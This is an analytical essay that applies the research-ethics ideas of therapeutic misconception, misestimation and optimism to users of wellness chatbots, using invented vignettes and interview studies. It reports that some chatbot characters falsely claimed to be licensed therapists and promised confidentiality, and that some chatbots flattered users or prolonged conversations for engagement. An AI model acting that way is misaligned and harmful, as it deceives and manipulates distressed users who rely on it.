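# Therapeutic misconception, misestimation and optimism in users of wellness chatbots

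## What are therapeutic misconception, misestimation and optimism?

Therapeutic misconception, therapeutic misestimation and therapeutic optimism are terms from research ethics for what patients believe or hope when they join a clinical trial. A patient with a therapeutic misconception thinks the trial is meant to give her personal care, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. A patient with a therapeutic misestimation may understand the purpose but gets the odds wrong, usually by expecting more benefit or less harm than the evidence supports. A patient with therapeutic optimism knows both the purpose and the odds, and hopes for the best outcome for herself.

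These attitudes also occur outside trials. People who talk to chatbots about loneliness, stress or low mood can misunderstand what the program is for, overestimate how much it will help, or simply hope that it helps. The difference matters for consent, because someone with a wrong idea of what they are agreeing to may not have consented to it at all. It also matters for the remedy, since more information might correct one of these attitudes and leave another unchanged.

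### Informed consent

Sam Horng and Christine Grady, two bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, distinguished the three terms in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (2003). They began with four elements that a decision to join a study should include. The person must be competent to make the decision, the researchers must disclose the relevant information, the person must understand it, and the choice must be voluntary.

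Understanding, in the narrow sense, means grasping what the disclosed information says, while appreciation means applying it to oneself. A driver who can explain how alcohol slows reactions, but believes his own stay sharp after four drinks, understands the fact without appreciating it. Horng and Grady take this distinction from a textbook on informed consent, but in an endnote they include appreciation in their own use of "understanding". So when they ask whether a patient understands a trial, they are asking both whether he took in the facts and whether he believes they apply to him. The endnote is easy to miss, but it matters because the original work on therapeutic misconception was largely about failures of appreciation.

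### The interviews of 1982

Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined "therapeutic misconception" in 1982, after interviewing psychiatric patients who were taking part in clinical trials. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) write in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* that these trials all assigned patients to treatments at random (randomisation) and gave some patients a placebo, an inactive pill, or no treatment. The trials were also double-blind, they add, meaning that neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking what.

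Each of these methods protects the trial's result from bias. If doctors gave the new drug to the patients they thought most likely to benefit, nobody could tell whether the drug or the choice of patients had made the difference. But each method also removes something patients would expect from ordinary care, where a doctor chooses a drug for the individual patient and changes it if it fails. Many of the patients did not realise this and believed that someone had chosen their medication because it was best for them.

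One interview became the standard illustration of therapeutic misconception. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* reports a 2021 lecture in which Appelbaum retold it. A college-educated woman of 25 had joined a study that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the study was meant to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups, including the placebo group, and mentioned that assignment would be random and double-blind. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She thought each person would probably get the medication she needed. Asked what "random" meant, she defined it correctly and compared it to a lottery. She then wondered aloud whether the study was really using a random procedure, and concluded that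 it was not.

She understood the consent form well enough to pass a written test on it, but she could not believe that the lottery applied to her.

In *False hopes and best data*, Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) argued that even people who show that they understand randomisation, blinding and placebos often still believe that they will deliberately be given the treatment most likely to help them. They attributed this to patients expecting a trial to meet the standards of an ordinary relationship with a doctor, which the need for valid results makes impossible. According to Psychiatric News, of the 88 psychiatric research participants in that work, 60% were unaware that assignment was random, 50% thought that their dose would follow their clinical needs, 44% did not recognise that they might receive a placebo, and 40% expected their needs to decide which group they joined.

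These percentages include two groups of people. Some didn't know about the randomisation, and a clearer explanation may help them. Others, like the 25-year-old woman, had already received the explanation and could give it themselves. The figures do not show how many participants were like her. They also come only from psychiatric studies, and some researchers objected at the time that confusion was to be expected in such patients. Later work weakened that objection, and in 2004 Appelbaum and colleagues reported therapeutic misconception in trials for a wide range of conditions.

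### Mark, Susan and Thomas

As the term "therapeutic misconception" spread, its meaning became looser. Some writers applied it to patients who misunderstood the purpose of a trial, others to patients who expected too much from one, and several combined both in a single definition. Horng and Grady objected that this made it hard to tell when consent was compromised. To distinguish the ideas, they described three patients with advanced colon cancer who all want to enter the same phase I trial.

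A phase I trial is the earliest stage of testing a drug in people, and its main aim is to find a safe dose. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional procedure. Three patients receive the lowest dose, and the team monitors them for serious side effects for a set period. Three more then receive a higher dose, and this continues, with the dose rising each time, until the drug begins to look toxic. Patients who enter early may get too little of the drug to affect their tumours, and those who enter late may get enough to make them ill. The investigator cannot adjust the dose to suit each patient, as a doctor in a clinic would, because the trial depends on each group receiving its scheduled dose.

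Mark, a 63-year-old retired engineer, tells the investigator that the trial will test how well the drug shrinks his tumour, that its purpose is to help people with no other options, and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. He thinks the risks are no worse than those of his previous treatment, but they are greater. He puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more, while the investigator puts it at 5%, based on similar earlier trials.

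Susan, a 45-year-old journalist, correctly says that the trial aims to find the highest dose that people can safely take. She has considered that she might be given a dose too low to work or high enough to cause severe side effects. Yet she calls the trial low-risk and estimates her chance of benefiting at around 30%.

Thomas, a 57-year-old painter, knows that the trial tests safety, and his estimates of benefit and harm are close to the investigator's. He hopes to be "one of the 5%".

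Horng and Grady use Mark to illustrate misconception, Susan misestimation and Thomas optimism. But Mark gets both the trial's purpose and the odds wrong, so a judgement about him is partly a judgement about misestimation. Either error can occur without the other. Susan only misestimates, and Horng and Grady note that a patient could mistake a trial for treatment while having realistic expectations of what it would do for him.

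Susan's error is measured against the 5% figure, which has since risen. Heynemann and colleagues compare three reviews of phase I cancer trials run through a programme of the US National Cancer Institute. Tumours responded on scans in 4.2% of patients in the trials of 1974 to 1982, 10.6% in those of 1991 to 2002, and 12.2% in those of 2000 to 2019. A response on a scan need not mean a longer or better life, and rates differ from one drug to another. Susan would still be too hopeful by the newest figure, but by a factor of about two and a half instead of six. A misestimation is always relative to some body of evidence, so a patient's error can shrink even if her estimate stays the same.

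Susan's 30% may be a misunderstanding, or she may have understood the 5% figure and interpreted it optimistically. Horng and Grady suggest two reasons why a person told "5%" might give a different estimate. She may doubt that a figure for a group applies to her, since she may differ from the group in ways that nobody has measured. Or she may treat a probability as the odds of a single event, while the investigator treats it as a frequency. For example, an investigator takes a 50% chance of liver damage to mean that half of her patients will have it. A patient may take it to mean that damage is no more likely than no damage, and be more willing to accept the risk. Horng and Grady admit that this is speculation, and add that a general tendency to misread probabilities would be a weak reason to tolerate misreading them.

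### Which errors Horng and Grady would tolerate

Horng and Grady assume that all three patients are competent and choose freely, and that the research team has told them the truth about the trial, so only the patients' understanding is in doubt. Horng and Grady's verdicts follow, with the circumstances in which they might accept an error that remains after an honest attempt to correct it.

| | What the patient does | Verdict | Possible exceptions, once correction has failed |
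|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic misconception | Conflates research with clinical care | Rarely tolerable | The trial closely resembles ordinary care; or it offers a high chance of personal benefit, or one that the patient cannot get elsewhere, especially at low risk |
| Therapeutic misestimation | Underestimates risk, overestimates benefit, or both | Sometimes tolerable | The error is not too large and is not the main factor in the decision |
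| Therapeutic optimism | Hopes for the best personal outcome | Always tolerable | None needed |

The reason for "rarely" is that a misconception concerns what the patient is deciding about. Mark is agreeing to be treated, but the trial does not offer treatment. The exceptions are cases where this makes little practical difference. In a phase III trial, which compares a new drug with the standard one in many patients, a participant's care may be close to what he would have received in the clinic. When the prospect of benefit is high, the trial probably serves the patient's goals even if he has misunderstood its purpose.

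Heynemann and colleagues report that, for Horng and Grady, the misconception is "always ethically problematic", which is stronger than the verdict in the 2003 paper. Horng and Grady do call a misconception problematic because, by its nature, it compromises the autonomy of a decision. But they also hold that other factors can make up for the compromise, so a misconception may sometimes be acceptable.

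They judge a misestimation by the size of the error and by how much the outcome matters to the person. Their example is a cellist entering a trial of a chemotherapy that carries a 90% chance of hearing loss. If he believes the chance is 10%, he is hardly choosing the option he has been offered. The same mistake might do less damage to the choice of someone who cares less about hearing. They write that one might plausibly argue that Susan's error is neither large enough nor important enough to her to spoil her decision. That is generous, given that she has advanced cancer and overestimated her chance of benefit sixfold.

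Horng and Grady find optimism the least troubling of the three, because hope does not compromise the autonomy of a decision. They add that it probably helps patients to heal and that researchers should support it. In their closing pages they are a little more guarded, and recommend tolerating it "in most cases". They also concede that hope can contribute to misunderstanding, and that it may be extremely hard to tell the two apart in a real patient. Hallowell, Snowdon and colleagues (2016) recount in *The role of therapeutic optimism in recruitment to a clinical trial* that Lynn Jansen later objected that Horng and Grady had treated optimism as one thing when it is two, a general trait and an attitude to a particular event.

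Horng and Grady add that even when a misunderstanding is tolerable, the people running the study should not encourage it. Researchers betray a patient's trust if they encourage a false belief because it might help him or because it makes the paperwork easier.

Sisk and Kodish, in *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials*, would replace the separate categories with a continuum of misperceptions. Heynemann and colleagues acknowledge the distinction but, for convenience, use "therapeutic misconception" for errors about both purpose and probability. A continuum suits someone like Mark, whose beliefs blend into one another. But separate categories have a practical advantage, because a patient who misunderstands the purpose needs a different explanation from one who misjudges the probability.

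### The consensus definition of 2007

Researchers still had no agreed definition of therapeutic misconception that they could use to count cases. In September 2005, a group of them met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill to agree on one. The resulting paper had sixteen authors, including Grady and Lidz, one of the three people who had coined the term.

Henderson and colleagues describe how hard it was to agree on the purpose of a trial. A draft question offered three answers: a study aims to help only the patients enrolled in it, only future patients, or both. Everyone agreed that the first answer was wrong, but they could not agree on which of the other two was right. Some held that a trial is never treatment and that any benefit to participants is a by-product. Others thought that helping participants could be a legitimate additional purpose. Practising doctors are also divided.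 In an earlier survey of oncologists, a fifth said that the main purpose of research for society was to secure state-of-the-art therapy for the participants.

The group avoided the deadlock by defining therapeutic misconception as not understanding that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, whether or not participants may also benefit. Whether a patient expects to benefit from a trial, or does benefit, therefore doesn't determine whether she has the misconception. Henderson and colleagues point out that a patient who had the misconception but did well in the trial can still have been wronged, if she lacked information that was essential to her decision.

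To make the definition measurable they listed five things that a participant should understand:

- The study exists to answer a scientific question for the sake of future patients.
- Some procedures may serve only the science.
- The risks and benefits are often less certain than those of standard treatment.
- A strict protocol usually governs the dose and the schedule.
- The doctor is also an investigator.

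The definition deliberately leaves out overestimated benefit. A misconception may well lead someone to overestimate the benefits or underestimate the risks and the alternatives, but Henderson and colleagues argue that it does not have to, and that people who understand the purpose of research can make any of the same errors. They agree with Horng and Grady that Susan has no therapeutic misconception.

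Taken literally, the definition also leaves out appreciation. The 25-year-old woman knew that her study was meant to find out which treatment worked best, so she seems to have understood its defining purpose, but she had trouble seeing what that purpose implied for her own pills. The item about the strict protocol might reveal this if the interviewer asked about her own case rather than about trials in general.

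### Three users of a wellness chatbot

A wellness chatbot is a conversational program that a company offers, or people use, for emotional support and well-being, and that no regulator has authorised as a medical treatment. The term includes apps sold for stress or low mood, and general assistants when someone uses them to talk through a bad week. It excludes programs that a regulator has cleared for treating depression.

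Most users of wellness chatbots are not in a trial, so they cannot have a therapeutic misconception under the 2007 definition, which concerns clinical research. They can still make the broader mistake of taking an activity for personal care when it has another purpose. The argument about additional purposes also applies here. A company may sincerely want its users to feel better, much as an investigator may want his patients to recover. A user can believe this without being mistaken, but she is mistaken if she believes that her own good determines how the program deals with her when it does not.

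This example and its figures are invented. Moira, Stuart and Tess have all been sleeping badly and feeling low, and all three subscribe to the same chatbot app. Like the cancer patients, they are competent and under no pressure. Before the first conversation, each reads a short, accurate notice that the app is a consumer product for general support, not a treatment, and that no clinician assesses users or follows their progress. The notice also gives the results of a good study. Out of every 100 people who use the app for two months, it makes 10 feel clearly better and 3 feel worse. The 10 are the app's attributable benefit, meaning the improvement that would not have happened without it. Other users may improve too, but they would have improved anyway.

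Moira, a 44-year-old school secretary, can repeat the notice almost word for word. But when her sister asks how the app decides what to suggest, Moira says it has worked out what is wrong with her and will change her treatment if she does not improve, as her doctor would. She thinks the lawyers put in the part about the app not being a treatment. The app does respond to what she types, which makes her belief easy to hold, but no person or part of the program judges whether she is getting better. Moira puts her chance of benefit at one in ten, because earlier attempts to get help did little for her, and she accepts that the app could make her feel worse. Unlike Mark, she has the odds right and is wrong only about the app's purpose. Like the woman of 25, she has the information but does not apply it to herself.

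Stuart, a 38-year-old electrician, is in the same position as Susan. He tells his partner that the app is a product that a company sells, and that no one at the other end is looking after him. He does not expect it to do a doctor's job. But he thinks it has a six in ten chance of lifting his mood, when the true chance is one in ten, so he overestimates it sixfold, as Susan did. He also sees no way it could make him feel worse.

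Tess, a 51-year-old translator, corresponds to Thomas. She knows the app is a consumer product, not a course of treatment. She gives both figures correctly when a friend asks, and she hopes to be one of the ten.

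## What do users get wrong about what a wellness chatbot is for?

Moira believes that her app is treating her. Many of the psychiatric patients in the 1982 study believed something similar about their trials, but they were mistaking research for treatment, and research has its own purpose, which can work against the patient. Therapeutic misconception can apply to people outside trials only if they mistake something else for treatment, and that thing also has a purpose that can work against them.

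Users may mistake a self-help product for treatment, a business for a carer, or an experiment for an ordinary service. One app can be a self-help product, a business and an experiment at once, but the comparison with a clinical trial fails at a different point in each case.

### A self-help product taken for treatment

A self-help product, such as a sleep workbook or an app that guides breathing exercises, gives people exercises and information to use on their own. In treatment, someone also assesses the patient, chooses a treatment for her, monitors how she responds and changes the treatment if it fails. A user who thinks her self-help app does all this is wrong about the kind of help she is getting.

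But a workbook has no purpose that competes with helping the reader sleep better. So this mistake, by itself, lacks the conflict that made the original therapeutic misconception troubling. It can still do harm, because a user who expects the app to notice that she is getting worse may put off seeing a doctor.

The comparison also fails on tailoring. A trial protocol limits how far treatment can be tailored to each person, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, and many chatbots also draw on earlier conversations. Moira therefore has to disbelieve much less than the woman of 25, who had to disbelieve the word "random".

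Moira misunderstands what a chatbot's tailoring is based on. The chatbot fits its replies to what the user says and asks for, while a therapist works from a judgement about what the patient needs, which may be something the patient is avoiding. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had diagnoses such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and who used general assistants for support. One participant said that a clinician starts with a questionnaire to see how bad things are, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind". Another liked being able to keep ChatGPT off subjects he did not want to discuss, but said that a therapist can return to a subject when the time is right and ChatGPT cannot. Purohit and Heuer describe the user's ability to steer the conversation as an illusion of control, because people in distress may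 steer away from what would help them.

### A business taken for a carer

A company that sells a chatbot wants to keep its subscribers, and it may also profit from longer conversations or from what people type. These aims compete with the aim of helping the user, which makes the chatbot more like a clinical trial. The company may need a user to stay on the app whether or not staying is good for her, much as an investigator needs a patient to stay on the protocol.

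In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the US over six months who used general assistants for emotional support. Several said conversations were hard to end because every reply closed with another question. When one participant told the chatbot to stop asking questions, it sent another reply promising not to bother her. Human therapy, by contrast, has breaks between sessions when patients can try things out for themselves.

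Hengesbach and Winters (2026) give a plainer example in *No license required*, written for two US consumer groups. They tested Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, some of them "therapists". Afterwards the platform sent emails saying "Therapy bot sent you a message". The emails contained only a link back to the conversation, not the message itself. They also report that since 16 December 2025 Meta has used what people type to its chatbots to target advertising at them.

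*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, traces the problem to training, arguing that developers optimise language models for engagement. This is too sweeping, because rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly is different from rewarding it for long conversations, although both can favour flattery over advice users would rather not hear.

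The comparison with research fails here for a different reason. A randomised trial has to assign treatments at random, so it must set the individual's interests aside at that step. A company doesn't have to set its users' interests aside, and may prosper because they get better and tell their friends. Carers have commercial interests too. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed a man who spoke of therapists' "greed factor" and trusted the chatbot more because he thought therapists held things back to sell another appointment.

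A chatbot company and a therapist in private practice both want to make money, but they have different duties. A therapist must keep confidences, may have to act when a patient is in danger, and can lose her licence for putting her income before a patient's welfare. A company that sells a wellness app has taken on none of these professional duties, though consumer law and its own terms still bind it. A user has a misconception if she thinks the company owes her what a therapist would. Stuart does not have this misconception, because he does not expect the company to have a therapist's duties to him.

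Some users are far from the therapeutic misconception. Five of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said they shared freely because their conversations might improve the technology for others. One hoped she had done her part. These users resemble trial participants who join a study because they know it is meant to help future patients.

### An experiment taken for a service

Some chatbot users are research participants, so the therapeutic misconception described in 1982 can apply to them without adaptation. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial that compared users of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with people on a waiting list. A participant who thought the researchers had put her on the list because she was less ill than the others would have exactly this misconception.

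People who do not know that they are part of a test are harder to classify. The best-known case is Koko, a non-profit service where people ask for emotional support and other users answer. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. According to Gizmodo, the people who answered could have the model draft a reply, then edit it, send it or reject it. They sent about 30,000 messages this way. Koko ended the test after a few days because, Morris said, it "felt kind of sterile".

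According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, Morris wrote that recipients rated messages written with AI help above those humans had written alone, but that the support stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Reports including Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) covered the criticism that followed, much of it about consent.

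Morris replied that there had been a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature when people signed up, and that the messages carried a note saying they were "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that he also claimed specific consent was unnecessary because users had accepted the standard agreement. His accounts are hard to reconcile, because anyone who had read the note would already have known that a bot helped write the message.

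It matters which account is right because Horng and Grady's categories are for people who have been told the truth and still get it wrong. If the recipients did not know about the model, Koko had failed to inform them. If they did know, they may have had no false belief at all. A recipient who missed the note would have been wrong about who wrote the message, but not necessarily about its purpose, since a person had chosen to send it, presumably to help her.

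Routine product testing is less visible than the Koko test and probably affects many more people. Software companies often give users different versions of a product and compare the results, and chatbot companies regularly replace the models behind their products. Vecchione and colleagues note that users typically have no say in such changes and no record of them. One man in their study had built a romantic companion on OpenAI's GPT-4o and said that the company had "lobotomized" her by withdrawing the model. A user whose chatbot becomes gentler overnight might conclude that it has worked out what she needs, when the company has moved her and thousands of others to a new version. Her mistake would be very similar to that of the patient who thought someone had selected her pill for her.

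Product testing still differs from a clinical trial in two ways. First, a company tests versions to improve its own product and may never publish what it learns, so the work may not count as research under the 2007 definition, which refers to generalisable knowledge. Second, the user never decided to take part. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had not decided to use a chatbot for emotional support either. They began with work or study and moved on to personal matters so gradually that one of them could not remember how it had started. General assistants usually have no equivalent of trial enrolment, when a researcher can ask patients what they think they are joining.

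Of the three mistakes, taking a business for a carer is closest to the original idea of therapeutic misconception, because it involves a purpose that competes with care and it applies to nearly every commercial chatbot. The mistake about treatment adds the belief that someone is exercising judgement on the user's behalf. Together they make Moira's broader mistake more precise: the user thinks that the program responds to her according to what a carer would judge to be good for her.

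### The case of Jane

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) brought the term "therapeutic misconception" to chatbots in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*. They accurately explain the original concept as a confusion between research and care, but change its meaning when they apply it to chatbots. In their usage, a user has a therapeutic misconception if she underestimates a chatbot's restrictions and overestimates its ability to give therapeutic support and guidance. Much of that is misestimation in Horng and Grady's terms.

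Their main example is an invented patient called Jane, who has depression and anxiety and travels about two hours a week for therapy. She loses her job, and her therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month. It will ask about Jane's mood every day, send the therapist weekly reports, and alert the therapist to any major change. When Jane seems distressed, it will offer cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Jane will then see the therapist only when she needs to.

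For a month Jane feels much better, and she tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Later a new job makes her anxious and low, and she writes to the chatbot about suicide. It responds with CBT exercises, reading material and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls. Jane complains to the therapist that the chatbot's responses were limited and that it could not give her proper care.

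Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon diagnose a therapeutic misconception, but they attribute several beliefs to Jane, and these come apart.

Jane may have thought the chatbot was a replacement for her therapist. That would be a mistake about its purpose, since the therapist had told her it was there to support the therapy. But her disappointment is thin evidence that she believed this, because a person can know exactly what a product is for and still complain that it does the job badly. The belief would also have been partly true, since the therapist's own plan replaced most of Jane's weekly sessions with daily chatbot conversations.

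Jane may have expected too much of the chatbot, especially in a crisis. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe a "marked overestimation of the benefits" and an underestimation of the risks. Susan made this error, and Jane could have made it too, even while knowing that the chatbot was an aid to her therapist. The story doesn't give Jane's estimate or the true odds, so we can't tell how large her error would be.

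Or Jane may have been wrong about whose interests the arrangement served. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon suggest that it might have been made for reasons unrelated to her needs, such as a shortage of specialists or the therapist's wish to monitor more patients and earn more. If Jane thought the plan was based only on her welfare when reasons like these had shaped it, her mistake would be closest to that of the patients of 1982. This is the most interesting of the three possibilities, but Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon give it only one sentence before returning to what chatbots can and cannot do.

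Jane also differs from the users discussed here because she is in care. A therapist who knows her recommended the chatbot, receives its reports and calls her when something goes wrong. Much of what Moira wrongly believes about her app is true of Jane's.

The rest of the paper has the same mixture. It lists four ways users come to have the misconception: misleading marketing, the bond people form with a chatbot, biased training data, and poor support for the user's autonomy. Marketing and the bond could well mislead someone about what a chatbot is for. But if developers trained a chatbot mostly on data from one population and it advises other people badly, those people have a faulty product. They may have expected it to work better, but they have not necessarily mistaken its purpose.

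Later researchers have adopted the broad meaning. In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, Chan and Tse (2026) analysed written reflections by 69 secondary school students in Hong Kong on whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Twenty-eight opposed the idea, 18 fully supported it, 16 would use one for trivial matters, and seven were unsure or took no clear position. Chan and Tse found a therapeutic misconception in students who thought that AI could "generate more suitable advice" and so offer therapy like a professional's. But this is a belief about the quality of the advice, and even if it is false, a student can hold it while knowing that the program is a commercial product. The students were taking a course on AI and its ethics and had tried out a chatbot as an exercise, so their answers are weak evidence about people who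 turn to one because they are unhappy.

### What users believe

The most direct evidence of a mistake about carers' duties comes from research on privacy. In August and September 2024, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used a general assistant such as ChatGPT for their mental health at least once a month. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Seven participants believed their conversations were protected by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law on the privacy of health information. In most cases they are not, because HIPAA binds certain healthcare organisations and the businesses that handle data for them, and most chatbot companies are neither.

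Some of the seven may not have had a therapeutic misconception. One woman's therapists had always had her sign a document promising confidentiality, and she assumed that the terms she accepted for ChatGPT contained the same promise. She was treating the chatbot as a therapist for legal purposes, which is close to the misconception. But someone might instead think that HIPAA covers all health information, whoever holds it, which is a mistake about the law that they could also make about a fitness tracker. One man thought that a chatbot with a database of research should also have access to "all the same procedures and laws", and his view is hard to classify.

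The sample is also too small and too narrow to generalise from. The participants all came from one recruitment website, whose users tend to be young and at ease with technology. Even in a random sample, seven out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 17% and 55%. The interviews do establish that the belief exists and that people reach it by different routes. Most participants had little information to correct it with, since 13 of them never read privacy policies.

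Kwesi and colleagues suggest that people conflate a chatbot's human-like empathy with human-like accountability. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that included two of the same researchers, complicates this. The team interviewed 21 US users in the summer of 2025, selecting only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Almost all nonetheless described that empathy as a simulation, and most said that a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care. Almost all still told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic. One man found it easier to share embarrassing things because he knew the chatbot had no real empathy.

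People may confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist without thinking that it is one. However, a few of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed assumed that an empathic chatbot would protect their information better. One said that if a company presented its chatbot as a source of empathy, he would expect the company to make security a priority, and he would share more. He did not expect this of ChatGPT. He based his expectation more on the role the company had given the product than on the warmth of its replies.

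Other studies have found users who know the limits of chatbots well. The 20 people whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed used chatbots for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but many said that a suicidal crisis, a trauma or a complicated family situation called for a person. They based these limits on their experience of therapy. One woman, waiting four months for professional help, talked to an AI because she had nobody else, but said she would phone her doctor if she were actively suicidal. The interviews are strong evidence against the idea that users in general mistake chatbots for therapists, at least among people who know what therapy is like. They are weaker evidence that users understand the business behind the chatbot. One man who called ChatGPT a friend was sure it would never lie to him or cheat him.

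The participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study also knew about the commercial motives behind chatbots. They compared the endless follow-up questions to the tricks of social media and said that companies wanted more engagement. Several had given their chatbot standing instructions not to flatter them. The man with the romantic companion said his brain knew that he was talking to "a literal robot that doesn't care", though his heart rate still went up. People like him carried on because therapy was too expensive, they did not want to burden their friends, or nobody else was available. Their hours of use alone might lead a researcher to suspect a misconception that they did not have.

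These volunteers were probably more reflective than most users, as Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge, and only eight of the 18 kept the study's diary. None of the four interview studies was designed to count therapeutic misconceptions, so the share of users who have one is unknown. The interviews suggest that few people think a chatbot is a therapist, but that more assume it has some of a therapist's duties, especially confidentiality.

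### Therapy language and fine print

Companies encourage that assumption when they describe a product in the language of therapy but deny in the small print that it is therapy. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon found both on the website of Woebot, a chatbot that used CBT techniques and has since closed. The site said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not evaluated, cleared or approved the product, and that it should not replace clinical care. But the site also offered "therapeutic solutions" and said that traditional mental health care is not always there when people need it, so a reader could fairly conclude that Woebot was meant as a substitute.

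Woebot's own messages were inconsistent too. It sometimes reminded users that it could not really understand what they needed, but it also sent them lines such as "I'm really proud of you". Some users in an earlier study said Woebot felt like a real person who showed concern.

Companies also advertise that therapists or university researchers helped build an app, which may be true but does not show that the app works. Some describe their apps as "HIPAA-compliant", although Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that the law often does not apply to them. People who have seen that label on wellness apps have some reason to expect the same protection from a general assistant, so the users who told Kwesi and colleagues that HIPAA protected them may have got the idea from such marketing.

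Some chatbot characters go further than suggestive marketing and claim to be therapists. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes conversations with characters that users had made with Meta's tools. When asked for credentials, one character claimed a doctorate, ten years of experience and a licence number, all fictitious, and promised complete confidentiality. Hengesbach and Winters tried five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, and all five promised confidentiality. The company's terms allow it to distribute and commercialise what users type. A notice at the bottom of the screen says that everything in the conversation is fiction, but a user cannot easily tell whether that includes the promise of confidentiality.

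These conversations show that a user can ask the right question and still get a false answer. They cannot show how many users are deceived, because there are only a handful of them and campaigners for tighter regulation ran some. If a user believes a false answer, "misconception" is too mild a word, because the product has misinformed her. Unlike the woman of 25, someone who believes an invented licence number has applied what she was told.

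US regulation gives companies a reason to write in this double way. According to Kwesi and colleagues, the law treats a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device, while a "general wellness" product that only encourages healthy habits avoids the evaluation the FDA requires of clinical tools. Which category a product falls into depends heavily on what the company says it is for. Replika, a companion chatbot, can offer to "calm anxiety" and help with stress and positive thinking without claiming to treat an anxiety disorder. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* calls this kind of wording a loophole and lists "life advice, coaching, and support" as the usual substitutes for "therapy".

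Two companies could therefore sell programs that hold much the same conversations, one as a device and the other as a wellness product. The conversations may look like therapy to users in both cases, because the legal difference lies in what each company claims about its product. How people use a product may not change its legal status either. General assistants, for example, stay outside device regulation even though many people use them for emotional support.

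FDA approval would mean that the regulator had examined the chatbot for a medical use. It would not give the company a therapist's duties, and Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon note that it does not guarantee confidentiality. A user could correctly regard an approved chatbot as treatment and still be wrong to think that the company must keep her secrets as a therapist would.

Moira said that the lawyers had added the disclaimer that her app is not a treatment. She may well be right, because a company has a legal reason to include one whatever its product does. Users can therefore easily dismiss the disclaimer as a formality, even though in Moira's case it is true.

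## How much do wellness chatbots help, and how much do users expect?

Stuart thinks his app has a 60% chance of lifting his mood, but the figure in the notice he read is 10%. His misestimation is his own estimate minus the notice's figure, or 50 percentage points. Moira and Tess both score zero. A user who expected less than the evidence supports would also be misestimating, and her score would be negative.

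As a general rule, misestimation is the user's estimate minus the best available frequency. Both figures have to refer to the same outcome, because feeling calmer tonight is different from scoring lower on a depression questionnaire. They also have to cover the same period, since an effect at four weeks may have gone by six months. Finally, they have to use the same comparison, meaning what the user would have had instead of the chatbot, such as a workbook, a therapy group or nothing.

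Stuart and Susan each overestimate sixfold, but Susan's error is only 25 percentage points, because she estimates 30% when the true figure is 5%. Percentage points are also easier to use for harms, where the true frequency may be so close to zero that even a small error looks huge as a multiple.

### Getting better and being helped

The comparison is the part that people most easily leave out. Suppose that 100 people with low mood use an app for two months and 40 of them improve. Another 100 people, similar in every way, go without it, and 30 of them improve. The app's attributable benefit is 10 in 100. "40% of users get better" is true, and "it helps 40% of users" is false. (These numbers are invented.)

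A user who says "about 40%" is therefore exactly right if she thought the question was "How likely are you to feel better?", but 30 points too high if she thought it was "How likely is the app to make you feel better?" The two questions sound almost the same. A researcher who asks the first and checks the answer against the attributable benefit will wrongly record a misestimation.

Moods rise and fall, and people tend to look for support when they feel worst, so they are likely to feel better in the following weeks with or without help. A user who downloaded the app in March and felt better in May can't know how she would have felt in May without it. Her own experience therefore doesn't do much to correct a wrong estimate of how much the app helps, and may even strengthen it.

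The 10 is also a net figure. The totals would be the same if the app had helped 12 people who would otherwise have stayed low and prevented two others from recovering.

A large trial published in July 2026 shows how much the subtraction can matter. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list, for 12 weeks. For each questionnaire, they counted how many of the students who had started above the clinical cutoff had dropped below it.

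| Started above the cutoff for | Below it after 12 weeks, Kai | Below it after 12 weeks, waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress | 58.3% | 54.3% | 4 points |
| Depression | 46.5% | 14.1% | 32 points |
| Generalised anxiety | 56.5% | 7.3% | 49 points |

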